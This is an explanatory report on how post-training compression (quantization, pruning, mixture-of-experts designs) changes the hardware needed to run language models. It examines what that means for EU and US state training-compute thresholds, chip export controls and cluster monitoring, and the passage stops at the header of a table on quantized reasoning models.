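# Post-training compression and the durability of compute-based AI governance thresholds

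## What do compute-based AI rules measure, and what do they assume?

Compute-based AI rules are laws and policies that use computing power to decide which AI models, chips or companies to regulate. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that impose duties on developers once training a model uses more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. Other rules restrict the sale of the chips that do the arithmetic, and some proposals would have governments monitor the data centres that house them. Compression, a family of methods for making a finished model smaller or cheaper to run, affects some of these rules more than others, because some are based on the computation used to train a model and others concern the hardware used to run one.

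### Training a model and running it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a vast body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, without changing its parameters.

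Compute-based rules count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training. It is different from chip speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. An Nvidia A100 chip has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, and Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. About 53,000 of these chips would therefore need a week to perform 10^25 FLOP, one of the figures in European law. Real training runs would take longer because they never reach top speed.

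For most language models there is a simple rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 has a plain origin. To predict a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, which makes four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include several worked cases. One is a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens:

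6 × (6 × 10^8) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP

Another model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The model with six times as many parameters took a little over half the compute. Parameter count alone doesn't determine training compute, because a small model can be trained on a large number of tokens.

The rule holds for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the calculation counts only those active parameters. A developer can also estimate compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached. The European Commission calculates about 10^23 FLOP for an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on chips running at half their peak speed of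 300 trillion operations per second. Under the guidelines, a developer can use either method if it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

Inference needs only the prediction step, so it takes about 2 × parameters operations per token. For the 600-million-parameter model, that is 1.2 billion operations. The model would have to process about 108 trillion tokens, three times its training text, to use as much compute as its training did. The developer pays for training once, while whoever runs the model pays for every token it processes. Removing parameters after training, or storing each of them in fewer bits, makes later tokens cheaper to process but doesn't change how much compute the training used.

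Compression reduces the computing resources needed to run a model, while better algorithms and better data are the main ways to reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given capability. Both make capable AI possible on less hardware, which is probably why people confuse them, but they can weaken different rules.

The word "post-training" adds to the confusion because it usually means a later stage of training, while post-training compression makes an already trained model cheaper to run. Developers first pretrain a model in a long run on a broad mass of text. In post-training, they fine-tune it on narrower sets of examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces successful attempts. Compression methods include quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits each, and pruning, which removes parameters that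 contribute little. Distillation fits the category less neatly because it trains a new, smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, but it has the same purpose of getting much of a large model's ability out of a smaller one.

### Three kinds of rule

Training thresholds attach duties to a model based on the total FLOP used to train it, regardless of the hardware it later runs on.

Chip export controls limit the supply of hardware. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the rules several times. The technical tests in these controls apply to the chip, mainly its speed, rather than any particular model.

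Monitoring of computing providers or clusters is still mostly a proposal. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required reporting of computing clusters that could perform more than a certain number of operations per second. Heim and Koessler point out that this is a different type of threshold, because it covers the mere possession of machines that can train or run models. Heim and Janet Egan have also proposed requiring large cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks do.

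The training-compute thresholds now in force or about to start come from the European Union and three American states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows SB 53 closely and starts on 1 January 2027, according to another law firm's note, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) does the same, though Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* shows that some of its duties begin a year later.

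| Rule | Training compute above | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content; partial exemption for open-source models |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | As above | All of the above, plus notice to the Commission within two weeks, model evaluations, assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, serious-incident reports, cybersecurity |
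| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026 | All frontier developers: a transparency report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: also a published safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Starts 1 January 2027 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement |
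| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Starts 1 January 2027 | Transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours; large developers file a disclosure statement from 2027, and publish a safety framework and undergo yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (history) | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Revoked in January 2025 | Notice to the government of planned and ongoing training, reports on the security of the weights, results of adversarial safety tests |

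The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold is in Article 51(2) of the AI Act, but its 10^23 FLOP threshold comes from guidelines that do not bind developers. The European Commission chose 10^23 because it is roughly the compute developers use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. To count as general-purpose, a model must also be able to generate language, or to make images or video from text, and it may still not qualify if its abilities are narrow. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to play chess is not a general-purpose model.

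The 10^26 compute threshold in Executive Order 14110 is still used in state law, though the order is no longer in force. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the one in the order, and California and New York use the same number. All three states also apply a revenue test. The heavier duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", a company whose group had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trained a model above 10^26 would still have to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it would not need a safety framework.

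Researchers and lawmakers have disagreed about which operations should count toward the compute total. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They wrote in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pretraining compute, and that downstream companies fine-tune so often that recounting each time would be a great burden. The EU total includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and the three state laws count the original training run plus the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The lawmakers' choice looks sounder today because developers have come to rely more on later training. How these laws treat a model derived from another, such as a distilled one, is a harder question.

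### Why count operations at all?

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is only an indirect measure of the harm regulators worry about, but it has practical advantages. Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, start from the regulator's need to find, among a great many models, the few that deserve an expensive examination. Testing for dangerous capabilities would be a better guide to risk, but it is laborious and requires a model that already exists. Companies can estimate training compute before they begin, because they plan large runs carefully, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data.

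Compute also tracks the cost of training. Using 2024 rental prices, and a fairly optimistic assumption about them, Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. A threshold at that level exempts most start-ups and university groups. It is also hard to game, because although a developer can tune a model to score badly or well on a particular test, with a given design and training method, less compute means a less capable model. Algorithms improve each year, so the same capability needs less compute. Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress in the field and not as evasion, which is fair as a description of motive, but it has the same effect on a fixed threshold.

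Heim and Koessler explicitly treat training compute as a "very crude proxy" for risk, not a measure of it. More training compute goes with lower loss, meaning fewer errors in prediction; lower loss tends to go with greater capability; and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. Each of these correlations is loose. Some abilities appear to arrive in jumps while the loss falls smoothly, and risk depends heavily on who is trying to do harm and how well society can defend itself. Later training weakens the proxy further, since by the estimates Heim and Koessler cite, it can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

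They conclude that a crude measure should trigger only light or provisional duties. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification, evaluation and risk assessment, and the findings should then determine which safeguards the developer must keep. Other fields of regulation work similarly. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and only then carries out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

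The filter comparison answers the criticism that thresholds catch harmless models better than the criticism that they miss dangerous ones. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and testing, and under the AI Act it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. If the filter misses a dangerous model, nobody is obliged to examine it. The AI Act partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds. The three state laws have no such remedy, since they define a frontier model simply as a general-purpose model above 10^26 operations. California's legislators acknowledged the gap in the findings at the start of SB 53. In AGORA's copy, they wrote that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may require further legislation.

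Heim has since supported a narrower use of thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study he co-wrote for the European Commission's research centre, recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time, and advises against trying to track a fixed level of capability. It also reports that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. Models now gain ability from longer reasoning when they are used and from training data written by other models, and a count of pretraining compute includes neither.

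### Three assumptions

Compute thresholds rest on three assumptions: dangerous capability requires a large training run, running a dangerous model requires scarce hardware, and few actors have the means for either.

The effectiveness of a training threshold depends mostly on whether dangerous capabilities require a large training run. If a developer can reach such a capability with 10^24 operations, a law that begins at 10^26 will not apply, however much hardware the model needs to run. If the capability takes 10^26 operations, the law applies even when the finished model fits on a laptop. Compression by itself therefore does little to weaken a training threshold. Distillation may be an exception, because a new model acquires ability from an old one.

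Export controls and cluster monitoring also depend on scarce hardware. They can slow or reveal the training of a model, which needs thousands of chips working together for weeks. They can limit the model's use only as long as running it also requires chips that are hard to get or housed in data centres large enough to notice.

The assumption that few actors are involved covers both training a model and running it, and it can hold for one but not the other. Few organisations can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations, though the number grows as computing gets cheaper, and Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every two years. How many can run the resulting model depends on whether the developer keeps the weights private and how much memory the model needs. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone whose machine has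 enough memory can run the model, and compression reduces the amount required.

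## What determines the hardware needed to run a model?

Whether a machine can run a model depends mainly on how much memory it has, and how fast the model runs for a single user depends mainly on how quickly the processor can read that memory. Arithmetic speed, the main measure used in export controls, matters much more when one machine serves many people at once.

### Memory for the weights and the text

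A machine that runs a model at full speed keeps all the weights in memory. The space they take is simple to calculate:

bytes for weights = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

*Kimi K2* describes a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Its weights take 2 TB of memory at 16 bits each, 1 TB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. The weights of a dense model with 32 billion parameters take 64, 32 and 16 GB at the same precisions.

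The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. To produce the next token, it looks back at all the earlier ones, and for each of them every attention layer (the part of the model that does the looking back) uses two lists of numbers. The "key" determines how relevant the earlier token is, and the "value" carries the information it contributes. Recomputing these lists for every new token would be very wasteful, so the program stores them in a key-value cache, which grows with the text:

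cache bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value, and the heads are sets of comparisons that a layer makes in parallel. IBM's Granite 4.1, a dense model with 30 billion parameters, has 64 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, at 2 bytes per number. Its cache therefore takes 262,144 bytes, or 256 KiB, per token. *LLM Architecture Gallery*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, gives the same figure. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, the cache reaches 34 GB, while the weights at 4 bits take only 15 GB. Compressing the weights therefore leaves most of the memory requirement in place for texts of that length.

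Newer designs shrink the cache. Kimi K2.7 Code, a June 2026 successor to Kimi K2 with the same dimensions, replaces the full keys and values with one compressed list of 576 numbers per layer for each token. With 61 layers and 2 bytes per number, that is about 69 KiB per token, or 18 GB for its maximum of 262,144 tokens. The trillion-parameter example therefore needs nearly 520 GB at 4 bits for a text of that length. The larger Kimi K3 has a cache that grows with the text in only 24 of its 93 layers, so it needs 27 KiB per token.

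### Speed for one user

A model writes one token at a time. For each token the processor has to fetch every active weight from memory, and it does only about two operations with each before it needs the next. The fetching takes far longer than the arithmetic, which gives an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights read per token

Using fewer bits per weight makes a model faster as well as smaller. At 4 bits, the example's 32 billion active parameters take up 16 GB. A machine that reads 1 TB per second can read them about 60 times a second, so it can generate at most about 60 tokens a second. At 16 bits, the limit would be about 15 tokens a second.

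Arithmetic is hardly a constraint in this example, since generating sixty tokens a second takes about 4 trillion operations per second, little more than 1% of the A100 chip's top speed. Long texts slow the model down because the processor also has to read the cache. With a full 18 GB cache, the processor reads 34 GB per token, and the limit falls to about 29 tokens a second.

The formula covers writing. When reading a prompt, the model can process many tokens together and use each weight many times per fetch, so arithmetic speed limits how fast it reads. The example model needs at least 6.4 × 10^15 operations to read a 100,000-token prompt, which takes about 20 seconds on an A100 at top speed. Writing can also exceed the formula's limit through speculative decoding, in which a small "drafter" model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. This can yield more than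 one token per fetch. Several of the recent models in Raschka's gallery come with a drafter.

### Why a mixture of experts saves arithmetic but not memory

Most of a language model's parameters are usually in its feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces each block with many alternative blocks, called experts. Raschka explains that a router then selects a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts per layer and selects 16 for each token, plus two that it always uses, according to Moonshot AI's model description page, *Kimi K3*. The next token may need a different 16, so all 896 must remain accessible.

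The trillion-parameter example therefore does 64 billion operations and reads 16 GB per token, while a dense model of its size would do 2 trillion operations and read 500 GB. It still takes up the full 500 GB of memory. The dense 32-billion-parameter model does the same number of operations per token and has the same speed limit, but takes up about a thirtieth of the memory.

The saving also applies to training, where the rule of thumb again uses only active parameters. Pretraining Kimi K2 took about 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A dense trillion-parameter model trained on the same text would have needed about 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

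Developers have largely accepted this trade. *Percent Active Parameters per Token* (Raschka) compares 75 models, 59 of which use less than a tenth of their parameters for each token. The idle parameters still appear to hold knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. So a small dense model may run as fast as a large mixture-of-experts model, but it will probably store fewer obscure facts.

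These calculations work only for models whose dimensions are public. The leading closed developers don't disclose their models' dimensions, and Li's estimates of model size, which are based on how much factual knowledge a model has, can be wrong by a factor of about three in either direction. Li thinks several closed models are plausibly larger than any open-weight model.

### What machines on sale in late 2026 can run

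The dense model fits on a gaming card. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* specifications list 32 GB of memory, so 16 GB of weights leave room for a long text. The maximum length depends on how much memory the cache needs per token. Granite 4.1 could hold at most about 70,000 tokens beside its weights, while Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model that needs 64 KiB per token, could just fit its full 262,144 tokens. Epoch AI, a research group, priced the card at under $2,500 in an earlier study of models that run on one such card, but by October 2026 it cost $8,500 on Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*.

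The trillion-parameter model needs a different sort of machine, though still a desktop one. In August, Apple (2026) announced a new Mac Studio with up to 512 GB of memory shared by its main processor and graphics processor. Apple's *Mac Studio* page lists a bandwidth of 1.2 TB per second for the top version, which limits the example model to at most 75 tokens a second at 4 bits. The model fits with little room to spare. Memory makers count in slightly larger gigabytes, so 512 GB is about 550 billion bytes, but the operating system takes some of that and 4-bit formats usually store extra scaling factors.

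The version with the faster chip starts at $5,499 with 96 GB of memory, and upgrading to 256 GB adds $4,000, or $25 per extra gigabyte, according to reports collected in *Mac Studio 2026* (Tsai, 2026). If Apple charges the same rate for the rest, a 512 GB machine costs roughly $16,000. Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* tested a $12,299 machine with 256 GB of memory and 4 TB of storage.

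The table compares the two examples with current open-weight models, including the largest in Raschka's gallery. The speed limits assume 1.2 TB per second and a short text.

| Model | Parameters (total / active) | Weights at 4 bits | Read per token | Speed limit, tokens per second | Smallest fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion / all | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB | 89 | One 32 GB gaming card |
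| Dense example | 32 billion / all | 16 GB | 16 GB | 75 | One 32 GB gaming card |
| Trillion-parameter example | 1 trillion / 32 billion | 500 GB | 16 GB | 75 | One 512 GB Mac Studio |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | 800 GB | 24.5 GB | 49 | Two |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | 1.4 TB | 52 GB | 23 | Three |

Kimi K3 is close to the limit of what a private person could run. Its weights take up 1.4 TB even though Moonshot AI already distributes them at 4 bits, so any further compression would start from that size. The model's page lists only one compatible Dell machine, the XE9780, a server with NVIDIA's B300 data-centre chips. Several linked Macs could also hold the model, and Apple says that linking them makes inference up to three times faster than on a single machine. Apple representatives told Jason Snell, whom Tsai quotes, that four Mac Studios can run from a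 single wall outlet.

### Running a model from slower memory

A user without enough fast memory can keep some or all of the weights in the computer's ordinary memory or on its storage drive. This is called offloading, and the same formula gives the resulting speed. If ordinary memory delivers 100 GB per second, a tenth of the bandwidth in the example, the trillion-parameter model could generate about 6 tokens per second. With a drive that delivers 10 GB per second, each token would take more than a second and a half.

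A fast graphics card that held a quarter of the weights each token needs would raise the speed only to about 8 tokens a second. The processor would read those 4 GB in 4 milliseconds, but the other 12 GB would take another 120 milliseconds.

Still, a mixture of experts makes offloading fast enough to be tolerable. A dense trillion-parameter model would have to read all 500 GB from ordinary memory for each token, which would take five seconds. Federico Viticci, another writer in Tsai's collection, cites about 17 tokens a second on a Mac mini with 16 GB of memory for a mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. At 4 bits per weight, that model would take up 17.5 GB, so some of its weights were presumably read from the drive.

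Six tokens a second is roughly as fast as people read, which is good enough for a conversation. It is much less useful for an agent, a model that works through a long task on its own. At that speed, an agent would need about four and a half hours to write 100,000 tokens.

### Why a data centre is cheaper per token

A processor serving one user spends nearly all its time reading the model's weights from memory. For each token from the dense 32-billion-parameter model, a chip that reads 1 TB per second and has the arithmetic speed of an A100 would need 16 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.2 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. If 78 people are using the model at once, the chip can read each weight once and apply it to all 78 texts in about the time it needed for one. This technique, called batching, is the main reason a data centre can produce tokens far more cheaply than a home machine.

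Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches because different users' tokens go to different experts. Kimi K3 selects 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so a batch must contain 56 tokens before the average expert receives one. A home user running two or three conversations therefore gains little from batching. A large provider spreads the experts over many chips and batches thousands of requests together, so the design suits data centres rather well, although it leaves home users with idle memory.

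The cache limits the gain from batching, because each user's text has its own cache. If 4,096 people use the trillion-parameter model at once, each with a text of 20,000 tokens, reading all 500 GB of weights once for the whole batch comes to 0.12 GB per token, compared with 16 GB at home. But each token also requires reading 1.4 GB of that user's cache. The data centre therefore reads about 1.5 GB per token, while the home machine reads 17.4 GB, about 11 times as much. With texts of 2,000 tokens, the home machine would read about 60 times as much.

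Home machines also sit idle, which raises their cost per token. A $16,000 computer generating 75 tokens a second, day and night for three years, would produce about 7 billion tokens at a little over $2 per million, before electricity. If its owner used it for an hour a day, the cost would be about $54 per million. A provider with customers in many time zones can keep its chips much busier.

### One copy and many copies

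Copying a file of weights costs almost nothing, but every running copy needs memory and bandwidth. If 10,000 agents used the trillion-parameter model, each with a working text of 100,000 tokens, the caches alone would take 70 TB, 140 times as much as the weights. On desktop machines, each agent would need roughly its own computer to write about 50 tokens a second, and 10,000 computers would cost around $160 million. A data centre could do the same work with far fewer chips, but it would still need hundreds.

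Compression lowers both requirements. It can make the hardware for a single copy affordable to a private buyer, and one copy is enough for someone who wants a model's help with one weapon design and can wait for the answers. But a company serving millions of people, or a government running thousands of agents to search for software flaws, still needs many chips even if compression halves the hardware needed for each copy.

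## How do quantization and pruning shrink a model, and what is lost?

Quantization accounts for nearly all of the drop from 2 TB to 500 GB in the trillion-parameter example. It rounds each weight to a nearby value from a short list, so the file stores only enough bits to identify that value. At 4 bits per weight, large models lose about 1% of their accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, and small models often lose more. At 3 bits and below, the losses can be severe, and they appear first in long reasoning.

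### Rounding a group of weights

The simplest method takes a small group of weights, finds the one furthest from zero and divides its size by the highest level available. The result is the group's scale. The program then divides every weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number and stores those whole numbers together with the scale. When the model runs, the chip multiplies them back:

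scale = largest absolute weight ÷ 7

stored integer = round(weight ÷ scale)

restored weight = scale × stored integer

The 7 is there because four bits can distinguish 16 values, and this version uses 15 of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7. *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* (2026) describes a program that uses these levels to run a modern model on a fifteen-year-old graphics card.

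For example, a group might contain the weights 0.82, −0.31, 0.05 and −1.40. The largest magnitude is 1.40, so the scale is 0.2. The table shows how quantization changes these weights at that scale, and how it changes them when adding a fifth weight of 14.0 raises the scale to 2.0.

| Original weight | Stored, scale 0.2 | Restored | Stored, scale 2.0 | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
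| −0.31 | −2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1.40 | −7 | −1.4 | −1 | −2.0 |
| 14.0 | (absent) | (absent) | 7 | 14.0 |

The rounding error can be as large as half the scale, so the outlier raises the maximum error from 0.1 to 1.0. Three of the four ordinary weights round to zero, and the fourth is off by almost half. The survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) identifies outliers as the main obstacle at 4 bits, because the error depends on the ratio of the most extreme value in a group to a typical one.

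Rounding only a model's weights saves memory and bandwidth, which is most of what a home user needs. A data centre operator who also wants faster arithmetic has to round the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes for each token. Activations have more extreme outliers than weights, so they are harder to round without damaging the model.

### What the better methods fix

Giving each small group of weights its own scale limits the damage from an outlier. If a whole layer shared one scale, a single weight of 14.0 could make millions of others round to zero, whereas with a separate scale for every 128 weights it could affect at most 127 others. Storing the extra scales adds an eighth of a bit per weight with one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights, and half a bit with one 8-bit scale for every 16.

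GPTQ, a method from 2022, rounds a layer's weights in order and, after each rounding, adjusts the remaining weights so that the layer's output on some sample text changes as little as possible. Suppose the second and third weights in the example, −0.31 and 0.05, always receive the same input, so that only their sum of −0.26 matters. Plain rounding changes the sum to −0.4. GPTQ rounds −0.31 to −0.4, adds the missing 0.09 to the next weight, and gets 0.14, which rounds to 0.2. The sum is then −0.2, which reduces the error from 0.14 to 0.06.

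AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) protects the weights that multiply the largest inputs, because errors in those weights distort the output most. If −0.31 were such a weight, AWQ might double it to −0.62 before rounding and halve its input to compensate. The doubled weight rounds to −0.6, which with the halved input has the same effect as a weight of −0.3, so the error is 0.01 instead of 0.09.

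Four-bit floating-point formats place more of their levels near zero, where most weights lie. The available values are 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. In the group with the outlier, the scale becomes 14 ÷ 6, or about 2.33, and the weights 0.82 and −1.40 come back as 1.17 and −1.17. That is poor, but better than 0 and −2. Of the two common versions, MXFP4 has one scale for every 32 numbers and allows only powers of two as scales, while NVIDIA's NVFP4 has a finer scale for every 16. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the scale itself is a significant source of error in MXFP4. These formats are attractive mainly because recent chips can calculate with them directly.

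Another approach, called rotation, mixes the numbers in a layer before rounding to spread an outlier's size over its neighbours, then reverses the mixing. Rotations transformed research on 4-bit integers, but they don't suit every format. When Zhang and colleagues stored both the weights and activations of Llama-3.1-8B in MXFP4, plain rounding kept 95% of the model's accuracy on five short benchmarks, while two well-known rotation methods kept 89% and 87%. According to Jokar, the leading mixture-of-experts models with 4-bit weights from 2025 and 2026 don't use rotations. Their developers rely on group scales, keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision, and often train the model to withstand rounding.

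That last technique, quantization-aware training, adjusts the weights through training, whereas the other methods work with the finished model as it is. The training program keeps a precise copy of the weights but rounds them every time the model makes a prediction, so the corrections push the weights towards values that still work after rounding. The rounding function is flat between sudden jumps, so it provides no useful slope for calculating corrections. The program therefore calculates each correction as though the rounding step weren't there.

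Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Beyond 4 Bits* that a full version of this method needs about 14 bytes of memory per parameter. For Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, that means 54 GB, compared with 1.9 GB for a finished 4-bit copy. At the same rate, the trillion-parameter example would need 14 TB, so developers would have to do this for the largest models, and hobbyists mostly have to use methods that need less memory.

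### Pruning

Unstructured pruning removes the individual weights that seem to matter least. This does little to speed up the model, because chips multiply large blocks of numbers at once and a zero in a block takes as long as any other number. The file also has to record which weights remain. If pruning removes half the weights of a 4-bit model, the rest take up an average of 2 bits per original weight, and a map of their positions takes another bit. The total falls from 4 bits to 3, so the file shrinks by a quarter rather than half.

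Structured pruning removes whole parts of a model, such as layers or experts, leaving an ordinary smaller model that runs faster on any chip. The program for the 2011 graphics card cut the experts in each layer from 256 to 128, with no change in accuracy on the tasks its developer tested. But those tasks may not have been the best ones for detecting losses. Results from Li's test of obscure facts, on which a model's total parameter count mattered more than its active count, suggest that rare knowledge would be lost first.

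Recent NVIDIA chips support a compromise. The program divides each run of eight weights into four pairs and keeps two of the pairs, a pattern regular enough for the chip to skip the zeros. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) applies this method to the experts of Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model. When half of the 4-bit model's expert weights were removed, its average score on six short benchmarks fell from 81.9 to 79.2, and its score on grade-school arithmetic problems fell from 93.4 to 88.7. Older methods lowered the average to between 67.6 and 75.1. The central calculation ran up to 1.65 times faster, but the whole system served users only 1.18 times faster. Pruning on top of quantization therefore saves less than a factor of two and, on this evidence, reduces accuracy more than good 4-bit rounding does.

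### Does more training make a model harder to compress?

Developers often train small models on far more text than would be efficient for training alone, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Two groups found in 2024 that this makes rounding more harmful. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) trained 465 models for *Scaling Laws for Precision*, quantized them after training and measured how much their prediction errors, or loss, increased. They fitted this formula:

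added loss ≈ C × (D^a ÷ N^b) × e^(−P/c)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits after rounding, while C, a, b and c are constants. Since a and b came out similar, the damage depends roughly on tokens per parameter. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into each weight, so rounding errors do more harm. If they are right, there is a point beyond which further training makes the quantized model worse. However, their largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and they trained on at most 26 billion tokens.

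*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar result with more than 1,500 quantized snapshots of the open Pythia models, which range from 160 million to 12 billion parameters:

added loss ≈ 0.017 × D^0.525 ÷ (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

Training a model on ten times as much data makes the damage from quantization 3.3 times as large, while giving it ten times as many parameters divides the damage by 1.7. Quantizing to 3 bits instead of 4 multiplies the damage by about 5, and quantizing to 2 bits instead of 4 multiplies it by about 45.

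A family of models from November 2026 gives some idea of how well this has held up. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, the 3.7-billion-parameter model was trained on 22 trillion tokens, or about 5,800 per parameter. The Pythia formula predicts that quantizing it to 4 bits would add nearly 0.6 to its loss, cutting the probability it gives to the correct next token by over 40% on average. The model loses 6.9 benchmark points, which is a real decline but probably much milder than such a large rise in prediction error would cause. The family's largest model, with 375 billion parameters and about 40 tokens per parameter, loses 0.74 points in NVFP4. The two results differ in format and architecture as well as in training, so the comparison is rough. It supports the direction of the 2024 findings, but the formula looks unreliable a hundred times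 beyond the data it was fitted to.

Both formulas describe models that developers quantized after training. For quantization-aware training, earlier laws had treated low precision as equivalent to having fewer parameters and assumed that the amount of data made no difference. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 268 experiments for *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* and found that it does make a difference, but a small one. With weights and activations both at 4 bits and groups of G numbers:

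added loss ≈ 0.158 × D^0.07 × (log₂ G)^0.78 ÷ N^0.22

Ten times the data now increases the damage from rounding by about a fifth, or by a little under half if only the weights are at 4 bits. A developer who plans for 4 bits from the start can therefore keep adding data, and rounding will cancel little of the benefit. The law also includes how much small groups help, which earlier versions left out. Its evidence comes from models with fewer than a billion parameters.

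### Longer reasoning

Benchmarks with short answers don't show how much compression can harm reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer, but They Do Not*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta (2026) compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. With only its weights at 4 bits, the model did nearly as well as before, but with its activations and cache at 4 bits too, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 66.4%. With 3-bit AWQ, accuracy fell to 47.0% and the average reasoning grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400.

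The longer reasoning cancels most of the speedup. At 3 bits, a chip reads three sixteenths as much weight data per token, so it can write up to 5.3 times as fast. But it has 4.5 times as many tokens to write, so each problem takes about 84% of the original time. Because the model solves far fewer problems, it also reads about one and a half times as much weight data per correct answer as the 16-bit version. The larger cache adds to the data it must read. The smaller file may still be all that matters to someone whose machine couldn't otherwise hold the model.

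The quantization method makes a big difference. With GPTQ, also at 3 bits, the same model scored 71.6% and its reasoning was only 32% longer. Model size also matters. A 14-billion-parameter model lost an average of four points under 3-bit AWQ.

In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in newer models. They compared accuracy and reasoning length on six benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning.

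| Model | Method | 4 bits: accuracy, points | 4 bits: reasoning length | 3 bits: accuracy, points | 3 bits: reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
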